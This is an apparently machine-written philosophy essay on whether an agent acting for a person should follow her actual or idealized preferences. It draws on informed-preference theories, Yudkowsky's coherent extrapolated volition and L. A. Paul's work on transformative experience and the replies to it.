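# Transformative experience and whether an idealized self is still the same principal

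## The question: whose approval should someone acting for you follow?

A lawyer negotiating a settlement, a doctor treating an unconscious patient, and software booking a trip all act for someone else. That person, whose approval sets the agent's task, is the *principal*. Several philosophers, and some people who design AI systems, think the agent should follow what the principal would approve of if she knew the facts and had thought matters through, even if she approves of something else today. Other philosophers study *transformative experiences*, such as parenthood or religious conversion, which teach a person things she could not have learned otherwise and change her core preferences. If learning the facts and thinking matters through changes a person as deeply as a conversion does, the agent may be following somebody else's approval.

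A post on the forum LessWrong, co-written by the pseudonymous contributor crazy88, illustrates why an agent might look past what its principal says. A woman reaches for a glass of bleach because she thinks it holds water. An agent that hands it to her has done as she asked and poisoned her. In a comment on the post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described what a machine would need in order to do better. By observing the woman, a machine can build an accurate model of how she decides, but that model will predict that she drinks the bleach. The machine therefore has to separate her values from her beliefs about the world, replace those beliefs with its own better ones, and run the model again. The model then predicts that she chooses water.

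The woman who reaches for the glass is the *actual self*, the person as she is now, with her present beliefs, values and confusions. The woman who knows about the bleach is an *idealized self*, a hypothetical version of the person with more information, better reasoning or more time to reflect. The *idealization procedure* is the specified set of changes that leads from the actual self to the idealized self. Here the procedure corrects one belief, and nobody would doubt that she is still the same woman.

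In a similar case from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky describes what goes wrong if a helper gives him box A in four ways. Fred will be disappointed. He will predictably wish he had chosen B, whereas if he gets B he will be content. He wanted the box with the diamond, and asked for A only because he guessed it was there. Had he known where the diamond was, he would have asked for B.

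All four descriptions favor box B, so it hardly matters which one the helper relies on. But they rest on different kinds of *endorsement*, meaning considered approval rather than a momentary wish. A person can give it beforehand, afterwards or only hypothetically. Fred will feel disappointment only after a box is opened, but he already wants whichever box holds the diamond. A woman deciding whether to have a child might be glad of her choice either way, and then the helper could not decide by comparing regrets, as in Fred's case.

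Yudkowsky thinks that if Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision, because humans extrapolate each other's wishes unreliably and are too fond of meddling for other people's good. He favors less deference when the helper is a machine with great power. In his view, a genie that warned Fred that his wish was dangerous, and then granted it on Fred's indignant orders, would not have helped him.

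The designers of today's AI assistants face a milder version of the same choice. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper with contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, distinguishes guidance that users authorize to bring their immediate actions into line with their own higher-order goals from guidance in which somebody defines or enforces those goals on their behalf. The two are easy to tell apart when the user can state her higher-order goals, but much harder when she would have those goals only after a long course of reflection that somebody else has specified.

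### Informed preferences before AI

The idea has a long history in moral philosophy. In 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered the view that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him. In 1971, John Rawls proposed that a person's good is determined by the plan of life he would choose after careful reflection, knowing the relevant facts and having a sense of what carrying out each plan would be like.

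The economist John Harsanyi brought the idea into welfare economics. His *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* distinguishes a person's actual preferences, which show in his choices and statements, from his informed preferences, which he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. If Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, which is useless against his type of the disease, when A is the best treatment, his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi thought economists should measure welfare by informed preferences because they leave out a person's errors and are still, in his view, the person's own.

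Asking what the informed person wants is a problem because his needs differ from those of the actual person. Someone who would like to see a film has reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of him already knows and has no wish to look it up. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) instead imagines giving an actual person, A, unqualified powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of himself and his circumstances. Railton calls the resulting person A+ and asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's position.

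Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is ill from dehydration and that milk would make it worse. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids, but after weighing all this, he would want Lonnie to want them.

Rosati (1995) grouped the views of Sidgwick, Rawls, Railton and the philosopher Richard Brandt as "Ideal Advisor" accounts. An *ideal adviser* is the idealized self when it tells the actual self what to want or do. A *full-information account* is the wider view that a person's good is what she would want for herself if fully informed. According to Loeb (1995), such theories combine the intuition that a person's good must somehow be connected to what motivates her with the intuition that motives are better when formed with full knowledge of the facts. Critics doubt that any one adviser could compare all the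 lives open to a person.

These writers describe different procedures. Sidgwick's formula adds only foresight, while Railton also gives the person cognitive powers that no human has ever had. Each addition removes a possible source of error but also makes the idealized self less like the person who needs the advice.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky wanted a goal that programmers could safely give to a superintelligent machine without having to write down a complete list of human values. *Coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) is his proposal that the machine act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown further together. He uses "volition" for what Fred can be said to want, as distinct from the box Fred picks. Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting point, since the machine might find that people would want a different machine. CEV concerns humankind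 as a whole, but extrapolating humankind may well depend on extrapolating individuals, as crazy88's post points out, so the question about a single principal still arises.

"Knew more" covers Fred and the diamond. People can also change their minds without learning new facts about the world, which is why Yudkowsky adds "thought faster". His example is someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would see a simpler way after another week's thought. He extends the phrase to thinking smarter, with more neurons or computing power, and admits that the present person will find the results harder to understand.

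The clause "more the people we wished we were" goes further, since it allows the procedure to alter desires. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and must be stopped, but this is a rationalization of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If the machine extrapolates Fred with his hatred reduced, this Fred rejects the plan and is horrified at his earlier self, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The clause about growing up together adds other people's influence, because a person who made all her decisions alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide to what she would actually become.

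Yudkowsky uses *distance* to mean roughly how hard it would be to explain the procedure's result to the present person. At short distance, she would readily agree once somebody explained it. At medium distance, where he puts Fred's change of heart about Steve, she would need extended education and argument before the result became obvious in retrospect. At long distance, she finds it incomprehensible. He thought that distance should weaken an instruction to do something much faster than it weakens a warning. If extremely distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for no reason that anyone can now grasp, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Later in the same text he made this rule optional, because he feared it would make the machine's starting design too hard to improve.

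### Correcting a belief or changing an aim

In the bleach, diamond and pneumonia cases, the procedure corrects a false belief about the means to an end and leaves the end unchanged. The woman wants water throughout, and Ron wants to recover. In his 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith puts the stock example of a person who drinks petrol thinking it is gin in the same class, and warns that such cases make idealization look easier than it is.

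Others change what a person wants for its own sake. Carlsmith describes Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would drop it if she learned that her passion came from a desire to impress a friend. She need not have any false belief about the cause. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask what he would prefer after "cognitive psychotherapy", in which he would repeatedly and vividly confront his desires with the relevant information. The professor would already prefer Los Angeles if the thought of detaching himself from Harvard did not appall him, and Velleman remarks that the therapy might well extinguish this aversion. Perhaps the aversion is only an obstacle to a better life. But it could equally be loyalty to a place he loves, and then the therapy would remove part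 of his good rather than inform him about it.

Fred is wrong about his own motive for planning to murder Steve, and information alone can correct that mistake. But the machine also reduces his hatred, based on another of his wishes. Harsanyi similarly holds that if a drug addict decides on careful reflection that he would be better off without the drug, and seriously tries to stop, then stopping is his real preference even though he gives in to the urge. In both cases, something the actual person already wants supports the change of aim. This is less clear in Betty's case, unless she already minds being moved by a wish to impress.

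Carlsmith imagines a robot whose goal, to make paperclips, sits in a separate slot in its design, so its makers could expand its knowledge as much as they liked and check that the goal had stayed the same. He argues that human beings have no such slot, and that their beliefs, values and habits of thought are jumbled together. If he is right, Yudkowsky's recipe for the bleach case, which depends on separating values from beliefs, works cleanly only where that is possible.

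### What the idealized self's verdict is for

Suppose that Lonnie-Plus recommends clear liquids. On the *constitutive* use of the idealized self, the liquids are good for Lonnie because Lonnie-Plus recommends them. On the *evidential* use, they are good for Lonnie anyway, and the recommendation is a reliable sign of it. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) describes subjective accounts of well-being as constitutive, because on these accounts the right sort of desire "grounds, not merely tracks" the truth about a person's good. Carlsmith defines "idealizing subjectivism" as the view that something is valuable relative to a person if and only if, *and because*, she would value it after idealization. Without "because", someone who believed in values independent of every mind could accept the definition, provided that he expected idealized people to detect them.

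The difference affects how an agent should treat a strange verdict. The philosopher David Enoch, whose argument Sobel sets out and answers, compares idealization to putting a fresh battery in a watch. Replacing the battery makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and accuracy would give us no reason to improve the watch. Enoch concludes that people who take the constitutive view have no good reason to idealize at all, unless they are openly revising the ordinary idea of value.

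Sobel replies that they do have one. A careful test of someone's favorite ice cream includes cleansing the palate between flavors, even though the best flavor is just whichever one the taster likes most. Cleansing gives the taster an accurate idea of each flavor, and full information does the same for the options in a life. I find this a good answer for ice cream. It works for lives only if the idealized self can get an accurate idea of each option and still judge on behalf of the original person, and transformative experiences cast doubt on whether it can.

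Railton does not clearly belong to either side. Many people read him as a constitutive theorist, yet he writes that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make clear liquids good for him and also explain why Lonnie-Plus has the wants he does. He adds in a footnote that giving someone the knowledge and capacities of A+ may disturb the psychology the exercise is meant to measure. This worry is natural for someone who treats the idealized self as a measuring instrument.

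Crazy88's post treats CEV as evidential, meant to help a machine find out reasonably accurately what people value without having to define value. This reading protects CEV from some objections, since a method for finding something out can be good despite its flaws. Yudkowsky's own text fits the reading less neatly, because he writes that all he can do is take the reply he would give if he knew more and thought faster, "and call it the right answer".

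### Assigning ideal traits or running a process forward

A footnote to the same post also distinguishes *idealizing* from *extrapolating*. To idealize someone is to assign ideal traits to a version of her, such as logical omniscience or infinite speed of thought, without saying how she would acquire them. To extrapolate is to start from the actual person and work out what she would be like after certain changes or experiences. An extrapolated person need not be ideal in any respect. CEV extrapolates, while A+ is closer to idealization, although Railton starts from an actual individual. The post uses "idealized" for both, which is convenient as long as readers keep the difference in mind.

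Extrapolation proceeds in steps, so one can ask at any stage whether the person at that point would endorse the next step, or whether something has altered her values in a way she could not have expected. The steps can also diverge toward different results. Yudkowsky calls this *spread* and wants the machine to take it into account. An assigned ideal avoids the divergence, but then it is hard to say what makes the ideal figure a version of *her* rather than an excellent judge who knows her history.

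Yudkowsky saw how far extrapolation might have to go. He imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks how Fred's volition bears on a superintelligent machine's code. Fred would need years of education, new skills and answers to moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. He would probably write different code in different futures. Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would "recognize any of those future Freds" once they had rejected so many of his people's beliefs.

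Yudkowsky leaves that question unanswered. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change what a person values in ways she could not have foreseen. Long reflection, with new knowledge and perhaps new powers of thought, may be another such experience. Defenders of reflection can reply that it works through reasons a person can examine, whereas a conversion may simply happen to her. But if reflection does transform her, the self who emerges may not be the principal, and an agent that obeys that self may be serving someone else. Carlsmith doubts that it matters whether the two are the same person. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy and suggests that its attitudes could still determine what is valuable relative to him, even if it were no longer him.

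## Transformative experience: Paul's argument and the replies

Whether long reflection could turn the principal into someone else depends partly on what counts as a transformation. The Yale philosopher L. A. Paul gave the term its current meaning in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She uses it more narrowly than people use "life-changing" in everyday speech.

### Learning what something is like, and changing what you want

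An experience is *epistemically transformative* for a person if it teaches her something she could not have learned without having an experience of that kind. She learns what the experience is like, and can then imagine and recognize others like it. Paul (2022), in *At the Still Point of the Turning World*, adds that the experience has to be new to her, so the same event can be epistemically transformative for one person but not for another.

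An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes a person deeply, for example by replacing her core preferences or her sense of what kind of person she is. Paul's example in the 2022 lecture is Karl Marlantes, a Marine who discovered in Vietnam that he could take pleasure in killing, and came home caring about different things. Paul holds that he was, strictly speaking, the same person, but a new self. She reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that are both epistemically and personally transformative.

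Either change can happen without the other. In *The Transformative Experience*, a talk published by the website Edge, Paul imagines choosing breakfast in Thailand. You know you like pineapple, but you have never tried durian, a fruit that some people call ambrosia and others compare to a dead rat. The first bite teaches you what durian tastes like but is unlikely to change what you want from life.

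The philosopher Richard Pettigrew points out in a blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014), that a personally transformative experience need not teach you anything new. It matters to the theory of choice because it changes your *utility function*, the measure of how much you value each possible outcome. A tax official who grows slightly more cautious every year may end up with aims that would have dismayed her at twenty-five, without ever having an unfamiliar kind of experience. Carel and Kidd's *Expanding transformative experience* (2019) argues that many transformations are gradual.

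In the cases that interest Paul most, learning brings about the change in values. What Marlantes learned in combat about himself and other people changed what he cared about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* allows that the personal change may merely happen alongside the learning. This difference affects how much authority the new preferences have. If a new father cares less about his career because he has discovered how much his daughter matters, his new preference is based on something he has learned. If hormones alone produced the change, he may be equally content, but he has less reason to think that his earlier self was mistaken.

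### Vampires, parents and converts

Paul's *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of the book, imagines that you have a one-time chance to become a vampire. To set moral worries aside, Paul has the vampires drink animal blood. Your friends have all accepted, and they love it. They say that life has a purpose it never had before, and that a mere human cannot understand what they mean. Their reports are some evidence, since they have tried both lives. But they now judge by the preferences of vampires, so their enthusiasm does not show that a human has reason to want what they have.

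Paul's main real-life example is having a first child, the subject of her *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015). She thinks the exhaustion, the emotional intensity and the sight and touch of one's own newborn make up an experience unlike any other. In the Edge talk she adds that a parent's attachment depends on the particular child, whose character nobody knows in advance. Looking after other people's children is too different to be a guide. For most people the experience is also personally transformative. Some parents keep their old preferences, but Paul thinks nobody can know beforehand that they will.

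Religious conversion changes people through their beliefs. In the New Testament, Saul persecutes Christians until a vision on the road to Damascus turns him into the Apostle Paul. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry treats his conversion as a change in how he lived and who he was, not only in his opinions. A convert will often describe such a change as the correction of an error, though her earlier self might have described it as the loss of everything she stood for.

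According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Rebecca Chan applies this to Pascal's Wager. Pascal argued that a non-believer should try to believe in God, because eternal happiness outweighs anything she could lose. Chan replies that if faith would turn the non-believer into somebody else in the sense that matters for self-interest, the happiness would go to that other person, so the non-believer would have no selfish reason to take the wager.

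### The argument

Paul starts from *expected utility theory*, the standard account of rational choice. You list the possible outcomes of each option and judge how likely each one is and how much you would value it. Then you multiply the two figures for each outcome and add up the products. For an option A with possible outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on:

EU(A) = P(o₁ | A) × U(o₁) + P(o₂ | A) × U(o₂) + …

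Here P(o₁ | A) is the probability of outcome o₁ if you choose A, and U(o₁) is its utility, the value you place on it. You choose the option with the highest total. Real people do this roughly, and Paul accepts rough figures, but she assumes that utilities are real facts about a person's psychology, such as how strongly they prefer one thing to another, and that a person has to work them out to choose rationally.

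Her next premise is that, in choices such as parenthood, the value of an outcome depends largely on what it would be like for you to live through it. She calls this *subjective value*. People who write guides for prospective parents share the premise when they encourage readers to picture themselves in five or ten years. Paul grants that other things can matter, such as a wish to pass on one's genes, but the experience of having a child could be so good or bad that it far outweighs them.

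Paul then argues that nobody can know beforehand what an epistemically transformative outcome will be like. Her example is Mary, from a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has learned the whole science of color in a black-and-white room but has never seen any color, and she learns what it is like to see red only when she leaves. Before then, she does not know whether red will delight or frighten her, and even if she knew it would delight her, she would not know what that delight would be like. She might guess correctly that she will enjoy it, but Paul argues that she has no evidence for the guess, so it is not a rational basis for leaving the room.

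Suppose you are choosing between pineapple and durian for breakfast in Thailand, and you have never tasted durian. If your utility for eating pineapple is 6 and you are certain to get whatever you order, then EU(pineapple) = 1 × 6 = 6 and EU(durian) = 1 × U(tasting durian). You know the probability but not the utility, so the formula gives no value for durian. Deciding whether to have a child involves the same gap, which leads to others, because you cannot know how you will feel about your work, your partner or your cat once the child is there. Choosing means comparing the totals for both options, so Paul thinks the gap undermines a decision to stay childless as much as a decision to become a parent.

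Most of the rules decision theorists have for choosing under ignorance deal with unknown probabilities. Under *maximin*, you choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and under *maximax*, the one whose best outcome is best. Paul imagines a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant in the American Midwest. She can play safe and order the steak, because she knows roughly how much she enjoys a decent steak and how much she dislikes chewy seafood. You can apply these rules without knowing the probabilities, but you still have to know the utilities, which are missing for durian and parenthood.

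The remaining premise concerns the preferences that supply the utilities. Even if a woman could somehow assign a value to having a child today, having the child may replace her core preferences, and with them the value she assigned. The formula contains a single utility function, but hers would be different after the birth. In a passage of her book quoted in Ismael's *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination* (2019), Paul describes this as a choice between earlier and later selves, in which the earlier self cannot foresee from the inside the self she is making.

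Paul concludes that you cannot rationally choose whether to have children on the basis of what you think it will be like. The choice may still be rational on other grounds, as when a queen needs an heir or a farmer needs more workers. Paul thinks that prospective parents in affluent Western societies seldom decide on such grounds and would not want to.

### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution is to change what the person is choosing. You cannot know whether you will enjoy being a parent, but you can know whether you want to find out what it is like and who you would become. She calls the value of finding out *revelation*, and you can assign it a value in the formula before you have the experience. You then choose the experience for the sake of discovery, however it turns out, or reject it because you would rather not discover how your preferences would change.

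McQueen (2017), in *Choosing to be changed*, illustrates the idea with Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is deciding whether to work in a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She cannot assign a value to life in Syria, but she knows how much she values new experiences and the changes they bring. If she values them enough, Paul would consider it rational for her to go. McQueen separates two versions of the proposal. On the strong version, revelation is the only rational basis for choosing a transformative experience. On the weak version, this is true only for someone who wants to decide by the quality of her future experience, and she may also have other kinds of reasons. Paul holds the weak version, though McQueen thinks Paul's emphasis on experience pushes readers toward the strong one.

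The proposal has had few supporters. Villiger's (2024) literature survey, *Transformative Experience*, reports three main objections. First, if the unknown value of an experience can swamp everything else, it should be able to swamp the value of discovery too. Second, it is unclear what kind of value discovery has. If its value lies in what discovering is like, it cannot be known beforehand either, and if it lies elsewhere, Paul's own argument implies that it cannot settle the choice alone. Third, wanting to discover something does not help someone choose between two transformative options, such as having a child and moving to Syria.

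Wanting to find out who one will become is also a questionable motive. Julia's patients may not mind if that is why she came, but a child whose parents had her mainly for that reason might reasonably object. McQueen thinks Julia should first ask what she already values, which commitments she has made and what kind of person she wants to be. Reasons of this sort can justify her decision to other people, however Syria changes her. His approach gives the present self much more authority than revelation does, since revelation leaves it almost nothing to decide beyond whether to have the experience.

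Choosing an experience for the sake of revelation seems best suited to cases like trying a durian. Paul herself says that flipping a coin or trying the fruit "for the heck of it" is fine when little depends on the result.

### Can other people tell you?

Most critics attack the premise that nobody can know beforehand what a transformative experience is like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has brought up a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has some evidence about parenthood. Paul replies that a person with such close experience may know what parenthood is like, in which case she was transformed earlier. This reply is consistent with Paul's definition of epistemic transformation, which is relative to the person. But it leaves open how many prospective parents resemble Mary, and if few do, the argument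 applies to far fewer people than it seemed to.

Ismael thinks that few of life's choices resemble Mary's. Someone deciding whether to live in Tucson or New York, or whether to marry, has plenty to draw on in imagining the outcome, and she can imagine it well or badly. Ismael objects that Paul treats a difficulty that usually comes in degrees as an absolute barrier. The encyclopedia also describes a related point from Amy Kind, that a person with a good imagination might work her way up from babysitting to imagining parenthood. Both arguments are weakest for cases like gaining a sense, where a person has little experience to build on.

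Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predict their own feelings no worse for transformative outcomes than for familiar ones. If that is right, parenthood poses no special problem for predicting feelings. The result does not show whether people can foresee a change in the standards by which they will later judge their lives.

Other critics argue that you can know how good something will be without knowing what it will be like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that nobody can describe. Surely, they argue, it would be rational to look. According to the encyclopedia, Paul replies that people who choose in this way are not choosing on the basis of what the experience is like, whereas prospective parents usually want to. In the 2022 lecture, she says that a recruit can learn from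 veterans *that* combat will be awful but not *how*, so he cannot judge what it will do to him. Paul (2019), replying to critics, similarly says that a woman can hear that motherhood will make her happier and still not know what it will be like.

The mystery box example suggests that testimony can sometimes fill in the missing utility, but it is an easy case because everyone agrees. Testimony about parenthood varies, so Paul considers using statistics instead. She divides people into four classes according to whether they have children and whether they are better off than they would have been otherwise. If far more parents were better off than worse off, and most childless people would have been better off with children, a person could ignore her own expectations and have a child.

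The studies Paul cites, which date from 1989 to 2013, do not support the assumption. On many measures, parents with children at home were on average less satisfied with their lives than other people. Robin Simon's review found no sociological group of parents with higher emotional well-being than people without children. One study found greater satisfaction among fathers but not among mothers. Paul accepts that the evidence is mixed, but her objection would stand even if it were clear. If Sally decided by the averages, she would have to stay childless, even though she has always thought a child would make her happy. If the averages favored parenthood, Anne would have to have a child, even though she has always expected it to make her miserable. Paul finds both decisions bizarre because they ignore the women's own feelings.

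A defender of statistics could answer that Sally's and Anne's feelings belong in the data. Researchers could compare people who wanted children with people who did not, and Sally could then consult the results for people like her. Paul replies that psychologists were a long way from making such predictions, and that a person might still be unable to tell beforehand which group she belonged to.

Sarah Moss has developed a version of this doubt. Suppose half of the people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who is unsure whether she will have an epidural does not know that her chance of finding childbirth miraculous is one half, because she cannot rule out being among those who decline one. With parenthood there may be many such groups, and perhaps nobody knows which traits define them.

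### Uncertainty about your own utilities

Paul thinks that if you do not know a utility, you cannot use the formula. Pettigrew disagrees. People handle uncertainty about the weather by dividing the future into possibilities and giving each one a probability, and he proposes that they do the same with their own tastes. Instead of leaving U(having a child) blank, a woman lists the values it might turn out to have:

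EU(child) = P(U = u₁) × u₁ + P(U = u₂) × u₂ + …

Suppose she thinks, based on what she has heard from people like herself, that there is a 70 percent chance that parenthood would be worth 10 to her and a 30 percent chance that it would be worth 2 (the numbers are invented). Then EU(child) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. If a childless life is worth 6 to her, she should have a child. If she thought the chance of the better result was only 40 percent, the expected utility would be 5.2, and she should not. Pettigrew calls Paul's argument the Utility Ignorance Objection and this answer the Fine-Graining Response, because it divides the possible outcomes more finely.

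Paul had considered something similar in 2015. Her example was describing the possible outcomes of trying Vegemite, the Australian spread, as "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting". She objected that you cannot know from these words how intense the pleasure or disgust would be, only from experience. Numbers are less open to this objection than adjectives, but the woman has to convert other parents' reports to her own scale, so that a 10 for them means what a 10 means for her.

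Paul's main answer is what Pettigrew calls the Authenticity Reply. A person choosing how to live should value each possible future from her own point of view. If she uses other people's valuations where she lacks her own, the calculation may be correct, but the choice does not come from her in the way Paul thinks it should. Villiger notes that Paul, in her replies to critics, accepts that testimony can sometimes make a choice rational, though the choice is then usually inauthentic.

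That is a considerable concession, because according to the original argument the calculation could not start. The remaining conflict is between choosing well by the formula and choosing as oneself, and how serious it is depends on what authenticity requires. According to Villiger, nobody has given a satisfactory definition of authenticity. Ismael rejects the idea that an authentic choice must follow from the values a person already has. She thinks that being willing to change in unforeseen ways, as people are when they marry in good faith, is part of living authentically.

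Paul also allows an exception, which she calls reflective replacement. If scientists can predict very accurately whether an experience will be good or bad for someone, that person can rely on the prediction instead of trying to imagine the experience, and still choose authentically. For example, a person can authentically refuse heroin without imagining what addiction is like. But predictions vary in accuracy, so if better evidence about parenthood became available, the exception might cover that choice too.

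### Does the experience matter so much?

Some critics accept that nobody can know beforehand what parenthood is like but deny that this matters as much as Paul supposes. Bykvist and Stefánsson use the term "texture fetishist" for someone who values an outcome almost entirely for how it feels to live through it, and doubt that most people choose that way. Antti Kauppinen goes further and holds that a life choice should rest on something objectively valuable that builds on the person's past efforts and commitments. Rachel McKinnon discusses people considering a gender transition, many of whom suffer severe depression and are at risk of suicide. They may not know what life after transition will be like, but transition can still be the rational choice if the alternative is bad enough.

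Paul defends her argument by saying that the unknown experience might be so good or so bad that its value swamps every other consideration. She concedes that this isn't always the case. If Australia offered foreigners a large reward to try Vegemite, you could rationally accept without knowing how it tastes. Villiger defends her on parenthood and similar choices, arguing that the unknown value can always outweigh the known ones.

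Pettigrew's method weakens this defense. An experience that might be overwhelmingly good or bad has some probability of being so, which a woman can weigh with everything else. Known reasons are then outweighed only if the extreme possibilities are likely enough or extreme enough. In McKinnon's example, the known danger of not acting is very great, so outweighing it would take a good deal of evidence about the unknown experience.

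Other critics think Paul has misunderstood what decision theory is for. Pettigrew's post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014) explains that her main target is the expected utility formula as advice, which a person can follow only if she has access to her own probabilities and utilities. An economist may instead use the theory to describe the preferences that people reveal in their choices. A woman can then be rational in having a child as long as her preferences are consistent, even if she has never consulted her utilities. A theorist may also use the formula to evaluate a choice from outside. By that standard, someone who has a child because it rained on her birthday has chosen well if the choice maximized her expected utility, even though the rain was a silly reason.

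These uses avoid Paul's problem but don't solve it for the person who wants advice. They do suggest that the problem mainly affects people choosing for themselves. Someone choosing for another person has to rely on evidence about her anyway, so his inability to imagine her future from the inside is not a special failing.

Little of this dispute is settled. Villiger's open questions include when an experience becomes transformative, and whether people can choose transformative experiences rationally even if they accept all of Paul's assumptions. He finds that many critics of her argument still agree that it raises important issues, including how much people should worry about future changes in their own preferences.

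### When the prediction is perfect

All these replies help a person estimate an unknown value or manage without it, but they do not address the premise that the experience may change the preferences by which she judges. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, treat the two problems separately. In the first, a person cannot predict how valuable an outcome will be. In the second, she foresees that her preferences will change and has to decide whether to consider only her current preferences or her future ones too.

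Paul's Edge talk contains a case that isolates the second difficulty. A woman thinks of herself as essentially child-free. She loves her life and has no wish for children. Suppose that all the research, and everyone she knows, tells her that as a parent she would think parenthood by far the best way to live. Suppose too that they are right. With invented numbers, the situation looks like this:

| | Judged by her present preferences | Judged by the preferences she would have as a parent |
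| --- | --- | --- |
| She stays childless | 8 | 3 |
| She has a child | 2 | 9 |

She now knows every value in the formula with certainty, but the two columns lead to opposite choices. More testimony would only confirm the values, and fine-graining is no use without uncertainty. Revelation does not help either, since she already knows how her preferences would change.

The heroin case looked easier because both sets of preferences could agree. The person who refuses heroin does not want to be an addict, and an addict who looks back on years of misery may well wish she had refused. The child-free woman expects no such regret, because she would be glad of the child if she became a parent. If she stays childless, she will presumably be glad of that too.

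Paul sees a conflict between rationality and authenticity. If being rational means maximizing utility over the life to come, the woman should apparently give up her present self and let the parent she would become replace her, which Paul calls a kind of self-alienation. But if being authentic means respecting who she is now, she should refuse.

According to Villiger, Yoaav Isaacs thinks standard decision theory has an answer, because it tells people to act on their current preferences. On this view, the woman should use the left-hand column and stay childless. This is consistent, but it implies that a racist who expects travel to cure his prejudice has no reason to travel unless he already wants the cure or something else travel would bring. Using only the right-hand column has the opposite problem, because a drug that made people delighted to have taken it would count as a good choice for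 nearly everyone, whatever they had cared about before. Pettigrew proposes a weighted combination of the values of earlier and later selves.

The difficulty remains when people decide for someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes hearing parents who must decide, usually before their deaf child is three, whether she should have a cochlear implant. She might grow up to feel at home in a hearing community or a deaf one, and would probably value her life either way. With better forecasts, her parents would know more about the adult she would become in each case, but they still would not know which adult's preferences to follow.

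An idealization procedure can supply information that no real person has. It could give the child-free woman complete knowledge of what parenthood is like, so she would not have to rely on other people's reports. But if she could gain that knowledge only by going through the experience, or something very like it, she might end up with the preferences of a parent, and her advice to her earlier self would reflect those preferences.

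## Whether long reflection is itself a transformative experience

Whether reflection transforms a person depends on how much of it she does and on what else happens to her in the meantime. Accounts of an idealized self usually make her change sound like ordinary thinking, in which she learns some facts, checks her reasoning and takes her time. Paul's own examples of transformative experience, such as childbirth and combat, are much more violent. But the education of Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer and the enlarged mind of Railton's A+ also go beyond ordinary thinking.

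### From an afternoon's thought to centuries of study

Nora, an invented office worker, spends an afternoon deciding whether to report a colleague who pads his expenses. She remembers that he has done it before, and she notices that she dislikes him and tries to discount the dislike. By evening she has changed her mind, but a friend could have pointed out both things, so she has learned nothing that required an afternoon of reflection. Her core preferences haven't changed either, so her reflection meets neither part of Paul's definition of a transformative experience.

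A sustained effort of attention can go further. Ismael retells Iris Murdoch's example of a mother who thinks her son's fiancée undignified and uncouth. The mother makes herself set aside her social values and disappointed expectations, looks again, and comes to see the young woman as fresh and spontaneous. The change happens entirely in the mother's mind. A friend could have told her that she was misjudging the fiancée, and she might still not have seen it, so there is some case for calling the change epistemic as well as personal. But she has changed her view of only one person, and her idea of what makes anybody worth loving may be the same as before.

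Over decades, it becomes hard to separate reflection from the rest of life. Someone who reads moral philosophy for thirty years also grows older, buries her parents and makes friends who read the same books. The designer of an idealization procedure has to decide whether to keep these influences. Leaving them out produces something like the person in Yudkowsky's padded cell. Keeping them means the procedure includes friendships, bereavements and perhaps parenthood, some of which may be transformative whether or not reflection is.

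Nobody has reflected for centuries, so anyone imagining it has to work from something familiar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Zimmerman and Ullman of how people do this. Someone who has never eaten a yellow grape can form a sensible expectation from green and red ones. Similarly, a student who has changed her mind before can guess what ten years of study might do to her. She has far less to go on in guessing what five hundred years with an enormously enlarged memory would do. Gaining a new mental power is more like gaining a sense, where earlier experience is of little help. An enhancement that large would probably count as a transformative experience by itself, even if the thinking that followed were ordinary.

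### Why thinking might change the thinker

An idealization procedure may have to put the child-free woman through something like parenthood to inform her about it. Ismael's view makes this requirement more demanding, although she is one of Paul's critics. In her view, what a life is like for the person living it depends on emotional habits and ways of seeing that build up over years. She compares a day taken out of its life to a note taken out of its melody. If she is right, a short sample of parenthood would mislead the woman, and the procedure would have to put her through years of it.

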